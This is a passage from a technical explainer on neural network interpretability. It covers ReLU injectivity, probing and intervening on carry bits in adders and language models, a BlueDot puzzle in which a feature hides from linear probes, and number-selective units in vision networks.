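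The condition is also necessary. If the rows with w·x ≥ 0 don't span the space, some direction d is perpendicular to all of them. Moving x slightly along d leaves their outputs unchanged, and the other neurons, whose sums are negative, stay inactive.

An injective layer with n inputs and no biases needs at least 2n neurons. If no neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero for a given x, each neuron is active for either x or −x but not both, and injectivity requires at least n active neurons for each. Puthawala and colleagues show that in every layer of exactly this minimum size, the rows of the weight matrix come in opposite pairs, w and −cw with c positive. Such a layer is therefore the two-neuron copy from the start of this section, applied to n independent weighted sums, with some outputs rescaled.

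The same paper extends the condition to layers with biases by ignoring every neuron with a negative bias and testing the rest. A layer that passes is injective, but the paper also claims that every injective layer passes, which is false. For example, the layer (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(−x − 1)) is injective, because its first output minus its second is x + 1. Ignoring the second neuron, whose bias is −1, leaves only ReLU(x), which fails the test.

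A deep network can keep its input without doubling in width at every layer. After the first ReLU, all values are non-negative, so copying each value takes only one neuron.

### Random weights

A layer with random weights needs considerably more than 2n neurons to be injective. About half the neurons are active for any one input, so slightly more than 2n are usually enough for that input, but injectivity depends on the worst input for the given weights. When n is large and a layer has fewer than 2n neurons, some input direction almost always makes all of them inactive. A layer with fewer than 3n neurons therefore fails too, because an input can make nearly 2n of them inactive and leave fewer than n active.

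For independent Gaussian weights and no biases, Puthawala and colleagues proved that large layers are almost never injective below 3.3 neurons per input and almost always injective above 10.5. Others later conjectured a sharp threshold at 8.34. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2023) refuted this by proving that a ratio of about 7.65 is enough. The paper also predicted a threshold near 6.698, using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous.

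Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved that a sharp threshold exists and that the formula Maillard and colleagues proposed gives its location. The proof places the threshold between 4 and 7. The value 6.698 still comes from numerical calculation, without a guaranteed error bound.

Tests on random inputs would not reveal most of these failures. A layer with 100 inputs and 300 neurons is well below the threshold, so it is very unlikely to be injective. But the probability that a random input activates fewer than 100 neurons is only about 2 in a billion. A researcher could therefore recover a million random inputs perfectly and still be wrong to conclude that the layer is injective.

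Checking the weights directly isn't practical for large layers either. Puthawala and colleagues noted that the obvious method takes exponential time and left open whether a better one exists. Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete, even if every neuron has at most two nonzero weights and no bias. A single bad direction proves that a layer isn't injective and is easy to check, but there may be no comparably short proof that a layer is injective. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, every method's worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the layer.

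To recover text, a researcher doesn't need a layer to be injective on all real inputs, only on the finitely many texts of a given length. With random Gaussian weights and exact arithmetic, the probability that two different texts give an active neuron the same activation is zero. One neuron that is active for every permitted text would therefore determine the text. Arguments that language models give every prompt a distinct hidden state rely on similar reasoning. In practice, a single neuron has too little precision, because a text of 55 printable characters carries up to 361 bits, which take at least twelve 32-bit floats to store.

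### On/off patterns in trained networks

The pattern of active neurons also carries information, even without the sizes of their activations. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this in trained image classifiers. They record +1 for each neuron with a positive output and −1 for every other neuron, and call the result the sign code. In a ReLU network, this is the on/off pattern.

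To test how much information the code carries, they used only the signs in the last hidden layer. They classified each test image by a majority vote among the training images whose codes differed from its own in the fewest places. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, this method's error rate was within 3 percentage points of the network's own, but it did substantially worse in narrow or shallow networks. The comparison covered 540 models, including feedforward networks with six layers of 1,024 neurons.

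They then flipped the signs of 20% of the activations in every hidden layer without changing their sizes. Accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. In the opposite experiment, they kept the signs and replaced every size with a random number. Residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its input, still classified 93–95% of images correctly. The accuracy of feedforward ReLU networks fell by about 36 percentage points but remained far above chance.

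This comparison probably understates how much the sizes matter. After randomising them, the experimenters restored the original signs at every later layer, so random sizes could never switch a later neuron on or off. They did not similarly restore the original sizes after flipping signs. In a ReLU network, flipping a sign also gives an active neuron a negative output, which no real input produces. This can't fully explain the collapse, because tanh networks, where negative outputs are normal, also collapsed.

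A sign code is a string of bits, but it isn't necessarily a binary register. Each bit shows whether one neuron's weighted sum is positive, and it need not correspond to any variable of an algorithm. Even a ReLU layer with random weights has a sign code. The nearest-neighbour test depends on how many bits two codes share, so changing one of 1,024 bits changes a distance by less than 0.1% of its maximum, whereas changing the highest bit of an eight-bit register changes its value by 128.

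Sometimes the pattern holds a recognisable value. In the parity network, the number of active hidden neurons equals the number of ones in the input, so the pattern is a counter. A neuron that holds a single bit as 0 or 1 is active exactly when the bit is 1. But the neuron that stores a packed string is active for every valid string, so its entry in the sign code is always +1 and reveals none of the bits.

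Trace matching could show that part of a sign code is a register, but it requires a reference program, and Göring and colleagues' classifiers have none. Their experiments show that the code as a whole predicts the class, but not what the individual bits represent.

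## Trained networks that add: are the carry bits there, and are they used?

Unlike image classification, addition has a textbook algorithm, which adds two numbers column by column from the right. Each column after the first needs the carry from the previous column, a bit that is not in the input. The carry is therefore a one-bit register, and a researcher can calculate its correct value for every input.

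Take 01001011 + 11010110, which is 75 + 214, with eight bits for the answer:

| Column | First number | Second number | Carry in | Result | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 32s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 64s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 128s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

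The last carry is worth 256, but there is no column for it, so the answer wraps around to 00100001, which is 33 (289 − 256).

Hardware computes each column with a full adder, a small circuit of logic gates that passes its carry to the next column. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) compares this circuit with small trained transformers. But a network can also compute a carry without working through the columns one by one. The carry into the 8s column is 1 exactly when the parts of the two numbers to the right of that column add up to at least 8. Here those parts are 3 and 6, so the carry is 1.

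To add correctly, a recurrent network that reads one column at a time must record the carry in its state. If it reached the same state after two different beginnings, one with a carry and one without, it would give the same next bit for both and get one of them wrong. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) presents a recurrent adder in which one unit provably equals the carry. A feedforward network receives all the columns at once, so it doesn't have to keep a carry unless the designer builds one in, as Back de Luca and colleagues did.

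### An adder without logic gates

*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a small feedforward network trained to add 8-bit numbers with wrap-around. The programmer who trained it expected its neurons to act as logic gates, and thought it might need at least eight layers to pass a carry from the lowest bit to the highest. Three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons were enough, with 422 weights and biases in total.

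The write-up reports perfect accuracy on all 32,385 possible inputs, but there are 65,536 ordered pairs of 8-bit numbers. The smaller figure is the number of ways to choose two different numbers from 255 when order doesn't matter, so the test probably left out sums such as 5 + 5.

Bits enter the network as −1 and 1. The last two layers use tanh, and the first uses Ameo, a function that the programmer designed and described in *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*. Ameo outputs −1 for inputs up to −3, rises to 1 at −1, falls to −1 at 1, then rises to 1 at 3 and stays there. Because it crosses zero three times, a single Ameo neuron can compute the parity of two bits, which a single threshold neuron cannot do.

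To make the weights easier to interpret, the programmer repeatedly rounded those near simple values such as 0.25 and let training continue. A pattern appeared in which weights roughly doubled from one bit to the next. For example, the ninth neuron in the first layer has weights of 0.125, 0.25 and about 0.47 for the bits worth 1, 2 and 4, and uses the same weights for both numbers. (The printed table makes sense only if its rows start with the lowest bit, although the write-up's sample input starts with the highest.) Weights that double like this turn the bits back into one graded value and add the two numbers in the same operation. The write-up compares this to a digital-to-analog converter, the circuit that turns stored audio into a voltage.

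Let L be the sum of the values of the two numbers' last three bits, which lies between 0 and 14. The ninth neuron's weighted sum is about 0.25(L − 7.5). It is 2 lower if only the first number has a 1 in the 8s column, and 2 higher if only the second does.

| Who has a 1 in the 8s column | Carry in | Weighted sum | Ameo output | Correct result bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 0 | −2 to 0 | positive | 0 |
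| Both or neither | 1 | 0 to 2 | negative | 1 |
| First number only | 0 | below −2 | negative | 1 |
| First number only | 1 | −2 to 0 | positive | 0 |
| Second number only | 0 | 0 to 2 | negative | 1 |
| Second number only | 1 | above 2 | positive | 0 |

A negative output means the result bit is 1, for every possible input. In 75 + 214, L is 3 + 6 = 9 and only the first number has a 1 in the 8s column, so the weighted sum is 0.375 − 2 = −1.625. Ameo turns this into a positive number, so the result bit is 0. This one neuron computes what would otherwise take four full adders. The twelfth neuron does the same for the 16s column, using the input bits directly rather than the ninth neuron's output.

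This works because each result bit switches on and off at regular intervals as the total rises. The 8s bit, for example, repeats every 16. When the programmer replaced Ameo with a sine function, the network learned a similar solution, with weights that were fractions of π. Some result bits need several first-layer neurons with different periods. The later layers combine these neurons' signals and push the outputs closer to −1 or 1.

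### What a carry probe would find there

The write-up reports no probes, but we can use the printed weights and some counting to work out how accurate a probe for the carry into the 8s column could be. If all pairs of numbers are equally likely, always answering "no carry" is right 56% of the time.

| What the probe reads | Best accuracy with one threshold |
|---|---|
| The 16 input bits | 100% |
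| The fourth neuron's weighted sum, before Ameo | 100% |
| The fourth neuron's output, after Ameo | about 66% |
| The eight result bits | 75% |

A linear probe can already read the carry from the raw input, because "L is at least 8" is a threshold on a weighted sum of bits. Perfect probe accuracy in the first layer would therefore be little evidence that the network has computed the carry.

The fourth neuron's sum is close to 0.73(L − 7.5), which is positive exactly when there is a carry. The next layer receives only the output of Ameo, which is nearly the same for some totals with a carry and some without. A researcher who recorded the sums could match their signs to the carry on every input and might conclude from this alone that the network contains a carry register.

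The result bits don't determine the carry, since 8 + 0 and 4 + 4 have the same result but only 4 + 4 carries into the 8s column. A probe can still reach 75% by guessing a carry whenever the 4s bit of the result is 0. This kind of correlation matters for trained language models because probes for carries often score in that range there.

Intervening on the ninth neuron could show whether the network passes carries from column to column, which none of these scores would show. In a chain of full adders, changing the carry out of the 8s column also changes the 16s bit. In this network, the 16s bit should stay the same, as long as the later layers take it from the twelfth neuron.

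### Carries that appear before the network can add

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked when a carry becomes readable during training. They trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks, including binary addition with the lowest bit first. As they increased training compute, the loss on addition stayed almost flat over a wide range and then dropped nearly to zero.

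At each bit of the answer, the researchers trained linear probes for two values the textbook method needs: the carry for that column and the first number's next bit. They trained the probes on 10,000 examples, tested them on 1,000 others, and ran the same probes on an untrained copy of the network. They report the probes' loss, not their accuracy.

In 16-bit addition, while the transformer's loss was still flat, probes could already read the early columns' carry bits better than they could in the untrained network. Naidu and colleagues call such values quiet features. The next operand bit became readable only around the time the transformer's loss fell. With more training computation, the loss of many quiet-feature probes rose again. The researchers suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations, but they didn't investigate this. If so, a probe on a fully trained network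 could miss a value that was easy to read earlier in training.

To test whether the transformers used these values, the researchers erased each one along its probe's direction, with random directions as the control.

| Addition task | Value removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 64-bit | Carry | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.046 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
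| 16-bit | Next operand bit | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit | Next operand bit | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Removing the carry direction from the 16-bit adder increased its loss by a factor of about 40 million, to 0.031, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the network uses something along the carry direction, but weaker evidence that the network depends on it. Guessing every bit would give a loss of about 0.69, and a loss of 0.031 corresponds to giving the correct bit a typical probability of 97%. So the transformer still got most bits right, perhaps because later layers could work out the carry again from the two numbers and the answer so far.

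In the 16-bit network, the next operand bit is a clearer case of a value that a probe can read from a direction the network doesn't use. Every adder needs that bit, but removing the probe's direction had no effect, so the network must have obtained the bit some other way. After the same removal, the 32-bit network did worse than guessing.

### Carries in language models

Large language models represent a number as positions on a group of circles, according to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, and don't appear to store it in binary. They still have to handle carries between decimal digits, and several studies have read those carries from their activations. *Addition in Four Movements* reports that linear probes on LLaMA-3-8B detected carries in three-digit sums with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19 of 32, compared with 50% for guessing.

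Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found signs of a graded value much like the one in the 8-bit network. They studied the language model Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. In a smaller example, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11. The paper assigns the hundreds column a "carry potential" of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. Qwen's off-by-one errors were most common when this potential was close to a whole number, as they would be if the model estimated it with some noise and rounded down.

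A linear probe on the last layer read the carry with 96.8% accuracy. Wen and colleagues also pushed last-layer activations from the average for "result 4, carry 1" towards the average for "result 5, carry 2", and the output changed from 4 to 5. But those two averages differ in the result as well as the carry, and the last layer is close to the output, so the push would probably change the digit even if the model didn't use the carry.

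In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) ran a stricter test on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The model's developers released a copy from each stage of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Dalton probed the copy made after supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and the final copy, made after preference training and reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over 32 layers.

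| Value | Where the probe reads | Most common answer | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry | End of the prompt | 57.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| Incoming carry | Two-thirds through the reasoning | 57.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Incoming carry | Answer digits | 57.0 | 66.9 | 63.0 |
| Outgoing carry | End of the prompt | 54.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Outgoing carry | Two-thirds through the reasoning | 54.8 | 58.0 | 57.1 |
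| Outgoing carry | Answer digits | 54.8 | 74.9 | 72.2 |

The accuracies are stable across layers and training stages but low, which may reflect the limits of the probes more than those of Olmo. Each probe had at most 192 training problems for vectors of 4,096 numbers, and in the final model, probes for the highest columns of six-digit sums had only 17.

Dalton then tried to change the carry. If the carry into the tens column were removed in 27 + 35 = 62, for example, the model should answer 52. For 73 problems that both copies solved, Dalton moved the activation along the probe's direction to the average for the opposite carry, at one token in layer 16 or 24. Dalton measured how much this raised the probability of the altered answer relative to the original one, compared with moves of equal size in random directions. On average the odds changed by less than half a percent in either copy,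 and both confidence intervals included zero.

Two broader interventions also failed. The first searched for a part of the activation vector that would transfer the carry when swapped between two problems. The search selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions, and swapping them produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the fine-tuned copy and 12.5% for the final one. The second replaced the full activations of eight tokens at layer 27 and never produced the predicted answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) had tested a similar idea on single digits. For example, if the units digit of 578 is changed by importing activations from a sum whose units column gives 2 and a carry, a model that passes the carry on should answer 582 instead of 572. Dalton reports that those interventions also failed to update the carries properly.

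### Why pushing the carry might do nothing

The probes may have found something correlated with the carry rather than the carry itself. If the digits are random, someone who sees only one of the two digits in a column and guesses a carry when it is 5 or more is right 75% of the time. None of Dalton's average accuracies is higher. The problems in the study had balanced numbers of carries, so the figure would differ there, but the accuracies don't rule out a probe that mostly reads an operand digit.

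The model may also have had the carry in its written reasoning. Olmo often writes the carry down and can use it when processing later tokens. Dalton's other experiments show that written text can strongly affect the answer. On ten problems that both copies could solve without any reasoning, Dalton gave them a written solution with a wrong answer. The fine-tuned copy repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final copy seven times. Changing one activation may therefore have little effect if the written carry is left in place.

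Alternatively, the intervention may have had the wrong form. The carry could be spread over more tokens than Dalton changed, or lie along a curve that a straight-line change to the activations doesn't follow. The search for a swappable part did poorly even on the problems used to tune it (3.1% and 9.4%), so its failure may be due more to the search than to the model.

Dalton's results rule out the simplest account, in which the probe's direction at one of the tested tokens and layers is enough to set the carry. All three explanations remain possible, and more than one could be true. As Dalton acknowledges, the results also don't show that Olmo ignores carries.

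Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, show that the result depends heavily on the form of the intervention. They trained a small six-block transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. At these spaces, activations with different carries lay around a ring. For one middle column, replacing the activation vector at its space after the fifth block with one from a donor input made the digit follow the donor's carry in 84% of cases. For the next column up, the same replacement worked in only 15% of cases, because the carry was still mostly at a neighbouring space.

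The choice of donor made an even larger difference. In a test that replaced the vectors in every block, donors with the same column total gave success rates of 85–95%, while the average of unmatched donors gave about 10%, no better than guessing a digit at random. But when the column totals match, swapping the carry also swaps the sum of the total and the carry, so the experiment can't show which of the two the network holds.

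Naidu and colleagues and Dalton all studied transformers, which limits what we can conclude from their results about ordinary feedforward networks. A transformer keeps a separate activation vector for every token, so changing one vector leaves most of the layer unchanged. Later tokens can also draw on earlier ones. When a transformer writes out its reasoning, its output becomes new input, which gives it a memory that a feedforward network lacks. The two kinds of network may still use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that transformers and multilayer feedforward networks learn versions of one method for modular addition, where numbers wrap around at a fixed limit.

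The 8-bit adder would allow a much cleaner test. Its second layer receives only the 12 outputs of the first, so an experimenter who sets all 12 knows that no other copy of a carry can affect the answer.

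## A value that a linear probe misses: the BlueDot classifier

In the 8-bit adder, a neuron's weighted sum gave the carry perfectly, but its output after the activation function didn't. A whole layer can lose its linear copy of a value in the same way. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, built a small network with such a layer and set it as *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* in 2026. Solvers had to find the one feature that the layer stores differently from the rest and explain how.

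MiniLM, a language model with fixed weights, first turns a short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer feedforward network with ReLU neurons then turns these into eight outputs, each estimating whether the text has one of eight features: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. A text can have several features. For example, "Should I eat pizza?" is a question and mentions food. The network is right more than 95% of the time on each feature.

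The layer in question has 64 neurons. Most solvers call it layer 2, apparently counting from 0, since one of them describes it as the output of the third ReLU. The odd feature is country. One solver trained probes for it on successive layers:

| Layer | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | not reported |
| 2 | 43% | 96% |
| 3 | 96% | not reported |

About half the texts mention a country, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Linear probes for the other seven features all scored above 97% at layer 2. A dip like this is unusual. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, Alain and Bengio found that the class label in deep image networks becomes steadily easier to separate linearly with depth.

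### Why the value was still in layer 2

Layer 3's only input is the activations of layer 2, so the weights of layer 3 and the linear probe on layer 3 together form a probe of layer 2 with one hidden layer. This combined probe is right 96% of the time, which means layer 2 must have kept most of the information about country. For a feature that half the texts have, an error rate of 4% implies that layer 2 kept at least 0.76 of the 1 bit.

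The nonlinear probe's 96% confirms this, but we could conclude it without the probe. BlueDot's network has no connection that carries values from layer 1 directly to layer 3, and no memory outside the layers. With either one, country could vanish from layer 2 and reappear in a later layer.

### Four points that no line separates

The solvers found that country shares an axis with food. Food texts lie on one side of the centre and other texts on the opposite side, while texts that mention a country lie closer to the centre than texts that don't. We can reduce this to one number p per text, with values chosen for easy arithmetic:

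| Food | Country | p | p × sign for food |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 3 | 3 |
| no | yes | −1 | 1 |
| no | no | −3 | 3 |

A threshold at 0 perfectly separates food texts from non-food texts, but no single threshold separates country texts from non-country texts, because the country texts are at −1 and 1, between the non-country texts at −3 and 3. The country and non-country texts both have an average of 0.

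This is an exclusive-or, the parity of two bits. Let a be 1 for food texts and 0 for the rest, and let d be 1 if p is above the middle of its group (2 for food texts, −2 for the rest) and 0 otherwise. The country texts are then at (a, d) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the others are at (1, 1) and (0, 0). As with the parity of three bits, no weighted sum plus an offset can separate the two classes, because both pairs of points have the midpoint (½, ½), where the sum would have to be both positive and negative. Since p = 4a + 2d − 3 is itself a weighted sum of the two bits plus an offset, no threshold on p can separate them either.

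Multiplying p by +1 for food texts and −1 for the rest gives the last column, where a threshold at 2 separates the classes. The first solver did the same with the real activations, projecting every text onto the direction that separates country texts from others among food texts, then multiplying the result by the same +1 or −1. Linear accuracy on country rose from 43% to 93%.

The sign for food can't have supplied the answer by itself, because the two features are independent in the data. In *One axis and two features*, Pereverzev counted 365 texts with both, 381 with only a country, 386 with only food and 368 with neither. He also tested whether the country label was a logical combination of two other labels, trying "and", "or" and exclusive-or on all 21 pairs, and the best match was 51.2%. The exclusive-or therefore comes from how the layer encodes country, not from which texts mention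 one.

### One axis or two

Pereverzev tried simpler shapes before this one. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average was right 49.5% of the time. The length of the activation vector did better, because country texts have shorter vectors. With its sign reversed, length reached an AUC of 0.79, where AUC is the probability that a random country text scores higher than a random other text, and 0.5 is guessing. The squared projection onto the food direction reached 0.976, compared with 0.487 for a linear probe and 0.987 for a nonlinear one.

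Another solver, who won one of the prizes, described a plane rather than an axis. He trained nonlinear probes on only a few weighted sums of the 64 activations. One sum gave 94.7% accuracy on country and two gave 97.3%, as good as the full layer. In the plane that these two sums define, country depends on the distance from the centre. The direction from the centre predicts food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%.

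The two descriptions mostly agree, since a disc surrounded by a ring looks like a sandwich from the side. The plane is probably the more accurate description, and it would also explain why undoing the exclusive-or with food alone recovered 93% rather than the full 96%.

### Why the linear probe scored below 50%

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from activations, proves that if two classes have the same average activation vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including logistic loss and squared error. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average prediction, and a linear probe's average prediction is its prediction for the class average. If the class averages are equal, the average prediction is the same for both classes, so guessing it every time gives a loss no higher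 than the probe's.

The theorem doesn't limit accuracy, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC. In the four-point example, the rule "country if p is below 2" is right for three of the four groups, or 75%. A linear rule could perhaps do about as well on BlueDot's layer, although training with logistic loss isn't designed to find it. The 43% is for the probe that this training produces, and the best possible threshold may do much better.

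It also isn't a sign that the probe learned something backwards, because with equal averages the best weights are zero, and small chance differences in the training data decide which way the probe leans. Suppose the probe reads a and d and trains on 101 texts about food without a country and 100 texts from each of the other three groups. A least-squares fit then classifies only the first group correctly, so its accuracy on balanced test data is 25%. With 99 texts in the first group, it classifies the other three groups correctly, and its accuracy is 75%.

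The prizewinning solver retrained his linear probe ten times and averaged about 44.5%. Every run used the same texts, so any imbalance in them would affect all ten results, and the shortfall might not appear in a new sample.

### How ReLU removed one copy

The same solver found where the linear copy disappears. A linear probe could still read country from layer 2's weighted sums, before ReLU. Nearly all of that signal was in 53 neurons whose sums are negative for almost every text. A probe on these neurons reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 47.6% on the other 11. ReLU then replaced the negative sums with zeros, erasing the differences that the probe had read.

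The copy in the plane was already present before ReLU, where distance from the centre predicted country with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 94.8% after it. A layer's weighted sums can't create a new nonlinear code, so the solver concludes that layer 1 already held country in both forms.

Layer 3 turns distance back into something a linear probe can read. In the one-number example, two neurons are enough:

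ReLU(p − 2) + ReLU(−p − 2).

This is 0 for p = −1 and p = 1, and 1 for p = −3 and p = 3. The real layer works similarly in the plane. Each of its 16 most important neurons for country is inactive on one side of a line and increasingly active on the other. The active sides face outwards in different directions around the centre, so the sum of the neurons grows roughly with distance from the centre. A linear probe on layer 3 can read country from that sum alone.

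### Seven neurons out of 64

To find which neurons encode country, the prizewinner trained a nonlinear probe with a penalty for every neuron it used. Accuracy was 96.3% with seven neurons, compared with 96.7% with all 64. Those seven came from only about 11 regularly active neurons, since the 53 with negative sums output zero for nearly every text.

Seven neurons are enough to determine country almost as well as the whole layer. The network may not rely on these seven in particular, because the penalty selects one sufficient group and there may be others. The seven also aren't necessarily "country neurons", since the two weighted sums that define the plane can draw on every active neuron, and the same neurons also carry information about food and sentiment.

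To test whether the network relies on the plane, the solver replaced every text's position in it with the average position and left the other 62 dimensions unchanged. The network's accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, so it had no other usable copy of that feature. Accuracy on the other seven features fell by at most about two percentage points. Food and sentiment can also be read from the plane, so the layer must hold usable copies of those two elsewhere.

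### Changing the coordinate

The first solver used distributed alignment search to look for a single coordinate of layer 2 that controls the country output. The method trains a change of coordinates so that when one coordinate's value is swapped between two runs, the output follows the run that supplied the value. Here the coordinate was a nonlinear function of the activations. Swapping it flipped the later outputs, which the solver calls proof that the geometry is causally active.

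In the four-point example, the coordinate would be the distance from 0. A food text with a country is at p = 1, and a text with neither food nor a country is at p = −3. Swapping their distances but keeping their signs gives 3 and −1. The network should then output "no country" for the first text and "country" for the second, while both food outputs stay the same.

A flip of this kind is good evidence that the country output depends on the changed part of layer 2, but weaker evidence that the network uses distance itself. Flipping the parity of three copied bits also changed the output every time, although that layer held no parity. The solver's summary also includes no success rate or comparison with an untrained network, which matters because the search allowed nonlinear coordinates.

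The prizewinner's intervention is easier to interpret because he fixed the change in advance. He moved each text towards or away from the centre of the plane, keeping its direction and the other 62 dimensions the same. The network's answer flipped for 82.1% of texts without a country when he moved them inwards, and for 99.2% of country texts when he moved them outwards. The other seven answers changed in only 0.6–1.2% of cases.

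His plane came from a probe, so he also checked it against the network. For each text, he computed the direction in which a small change to layer 2 would alter the country output fastest. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these directions. The overlap between the plane they form and the probe's plane was 0.757, where 1 means identical and random planes score about 0.18. The probe's plane was therefore close to the one the network is most sensitive to, but not identical.

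Pushing the activations along one fixed direction, as Dalton tried with carries, would have failed here. Adding 2 to p moves a text from −3 to −1, where the network should find a country, but moves another from 1 to 3, where it should stop finding one. Averaged over many texts, these effects could cancel, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the value.

### What others have checked

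All these measurements come from the solvers' own posts. BlueDot lists more than 100 people whose submissions it judged correct, including Pereverzev, but its page doesn't name the feature, describe the geometry or give any figures. BlueDot's judgement therefore supports the answer but not the individual percentages. The probe results are better supported because three solvers separately examined the same network, and all found that linear probes fail on country at this layer while nonlinear probes succeed. The two interventions used different methods, and no one has published a replication of either.

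BlueDot chose this network because it is unusual, so we can't use it to estimate how often ordinary training hides a value from linear probes. Evidence from other models suggests that this is uncommon. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested six language models on 12 tasks each, and in 5 of the 72 cases a nonlinear probe recovered the answer when simpler readers did not. Even that count may be too high, because the simpler readers were the model's own output layer and a rescaled version of it, and a linear probe trained for the task might have done better. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), nonlinear probes improved on linear ones by at most about 0.75 percentage points at the layers that mattered. But training can stop linear probes from recovering a value that the model still uses, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

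## Counters in trained and untrained networks

BlueDot's odd feature had only two values, present or absent. A count has many values in a fixed order, so a network has more ways to store it. Suppose a layer records a count from 0 to 7, and the count is 5:

| Form | Activations for 5 | Suitable reader |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron equal to the count | 5 | Trace matching or a linear probe |
| Binary digits for 4, 2 and 1 | 1, 0, 1 | Trace matching for each bit, or a weighted sum with weights 4, 2 and 1 |
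| One neuron per number, from 0 to 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Trace matching for "the count is 5", or a weighted sum with weights 0 to 7 |
| Point on a circle, 45° per step | −0.71, −0.71 | One linear score per number, taking the highest |

A single weighted sum reads the first three forms perfectly. On the circle it reaches an R² of only 0.65, because 7 lies next to 0. But eight linear scores, one for each number, identify the count every time. The score for a number is the dot product of the activations with that number's point. For a count of 5, the score is 1 for 5, 0.71 for 4 and 6, and lower for the rest. (A ReLU layer would need offsets or pairs of neurons to hold the negative coordinates.)

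The intervention needed to change a count also depends on the encoding. To turn 5 into 6, an experimenter adds 1 to the single neuron's activation, changes two of the binary digits, or switches one number neuron off and the next one on. On the circle, going from 5 to 6 means adding (0.71, −0.29), while going from 1 to 2 means adding the opposite vector, (−0.71, 0.29), so no fixed vector increases the count by one at every position.

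### Units tuned to a number of dots

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for counts in a network that had not been trained to count. They used a convolutional network, which is a feedforward network where each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer. They trained it to sort about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, and it classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. They then removed the layers that classify the object and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures containing between 1 and 30 dots.

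More dots usually cover more total area, so the pictures came in three sets. The first had round dots of random size and spacing. The second kept total dot area and density equal across numbers. The third used items of various shapes and kept the convex hull equal, meaning the outline around the whole group. A unit counted as number-selective if its activation depended on the number of items (p < 0.01) and the picture set had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with number.

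Of the 37,632 units in the last remaining layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed the test for number selectivity, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Each selective unit had a preferred number and responded less the further the number of items in the picture was from it. The layer therefore had something like a separate detector for each number, with overlap between neighbouring numbers. The overlap grew in proportion to the number, so these units distinguish 2 from 4 much better than 28 from 30.

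More than half of the units prefer 1 or 2 dots. About a third (1,243) prefer 1 or 30, the two ends of the tested range, which matters more for whether they are number detectors. A unit that peaks at 30 might respond even more to 40, in which case its response simply rises with the number of dots. Testing this would require pictures with more dots. Nasr and colleagues looked for units whose response rises or falls steadily with number, which they call summation units, and found that they made up only 0.5% of the layer. The summation units in the last layer were also among the units classed as preferring 1 or 30.

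To test whether the selective units carry enough information to compare numbers, the researchers fed their activations for two pictures into a small two-layer network and trained it to decide whether the pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new pairs, against 50% for guessing. When they removed the summation units from the last three layers, accuracy fell to 77%. The small network is a nonlinear probe, so this result shows that the number can be extracted approximately from the activations, but not that the object classifier uses it.

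The same is true of a follow-up, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, which reports units tuned to empty pictures. Removing these units specifically impaired judgements of zero. But a network trained only to name objects makes no judgements of number, so the impairment shows which units the number task depends on, not what object classification depends on.

### The same units without training

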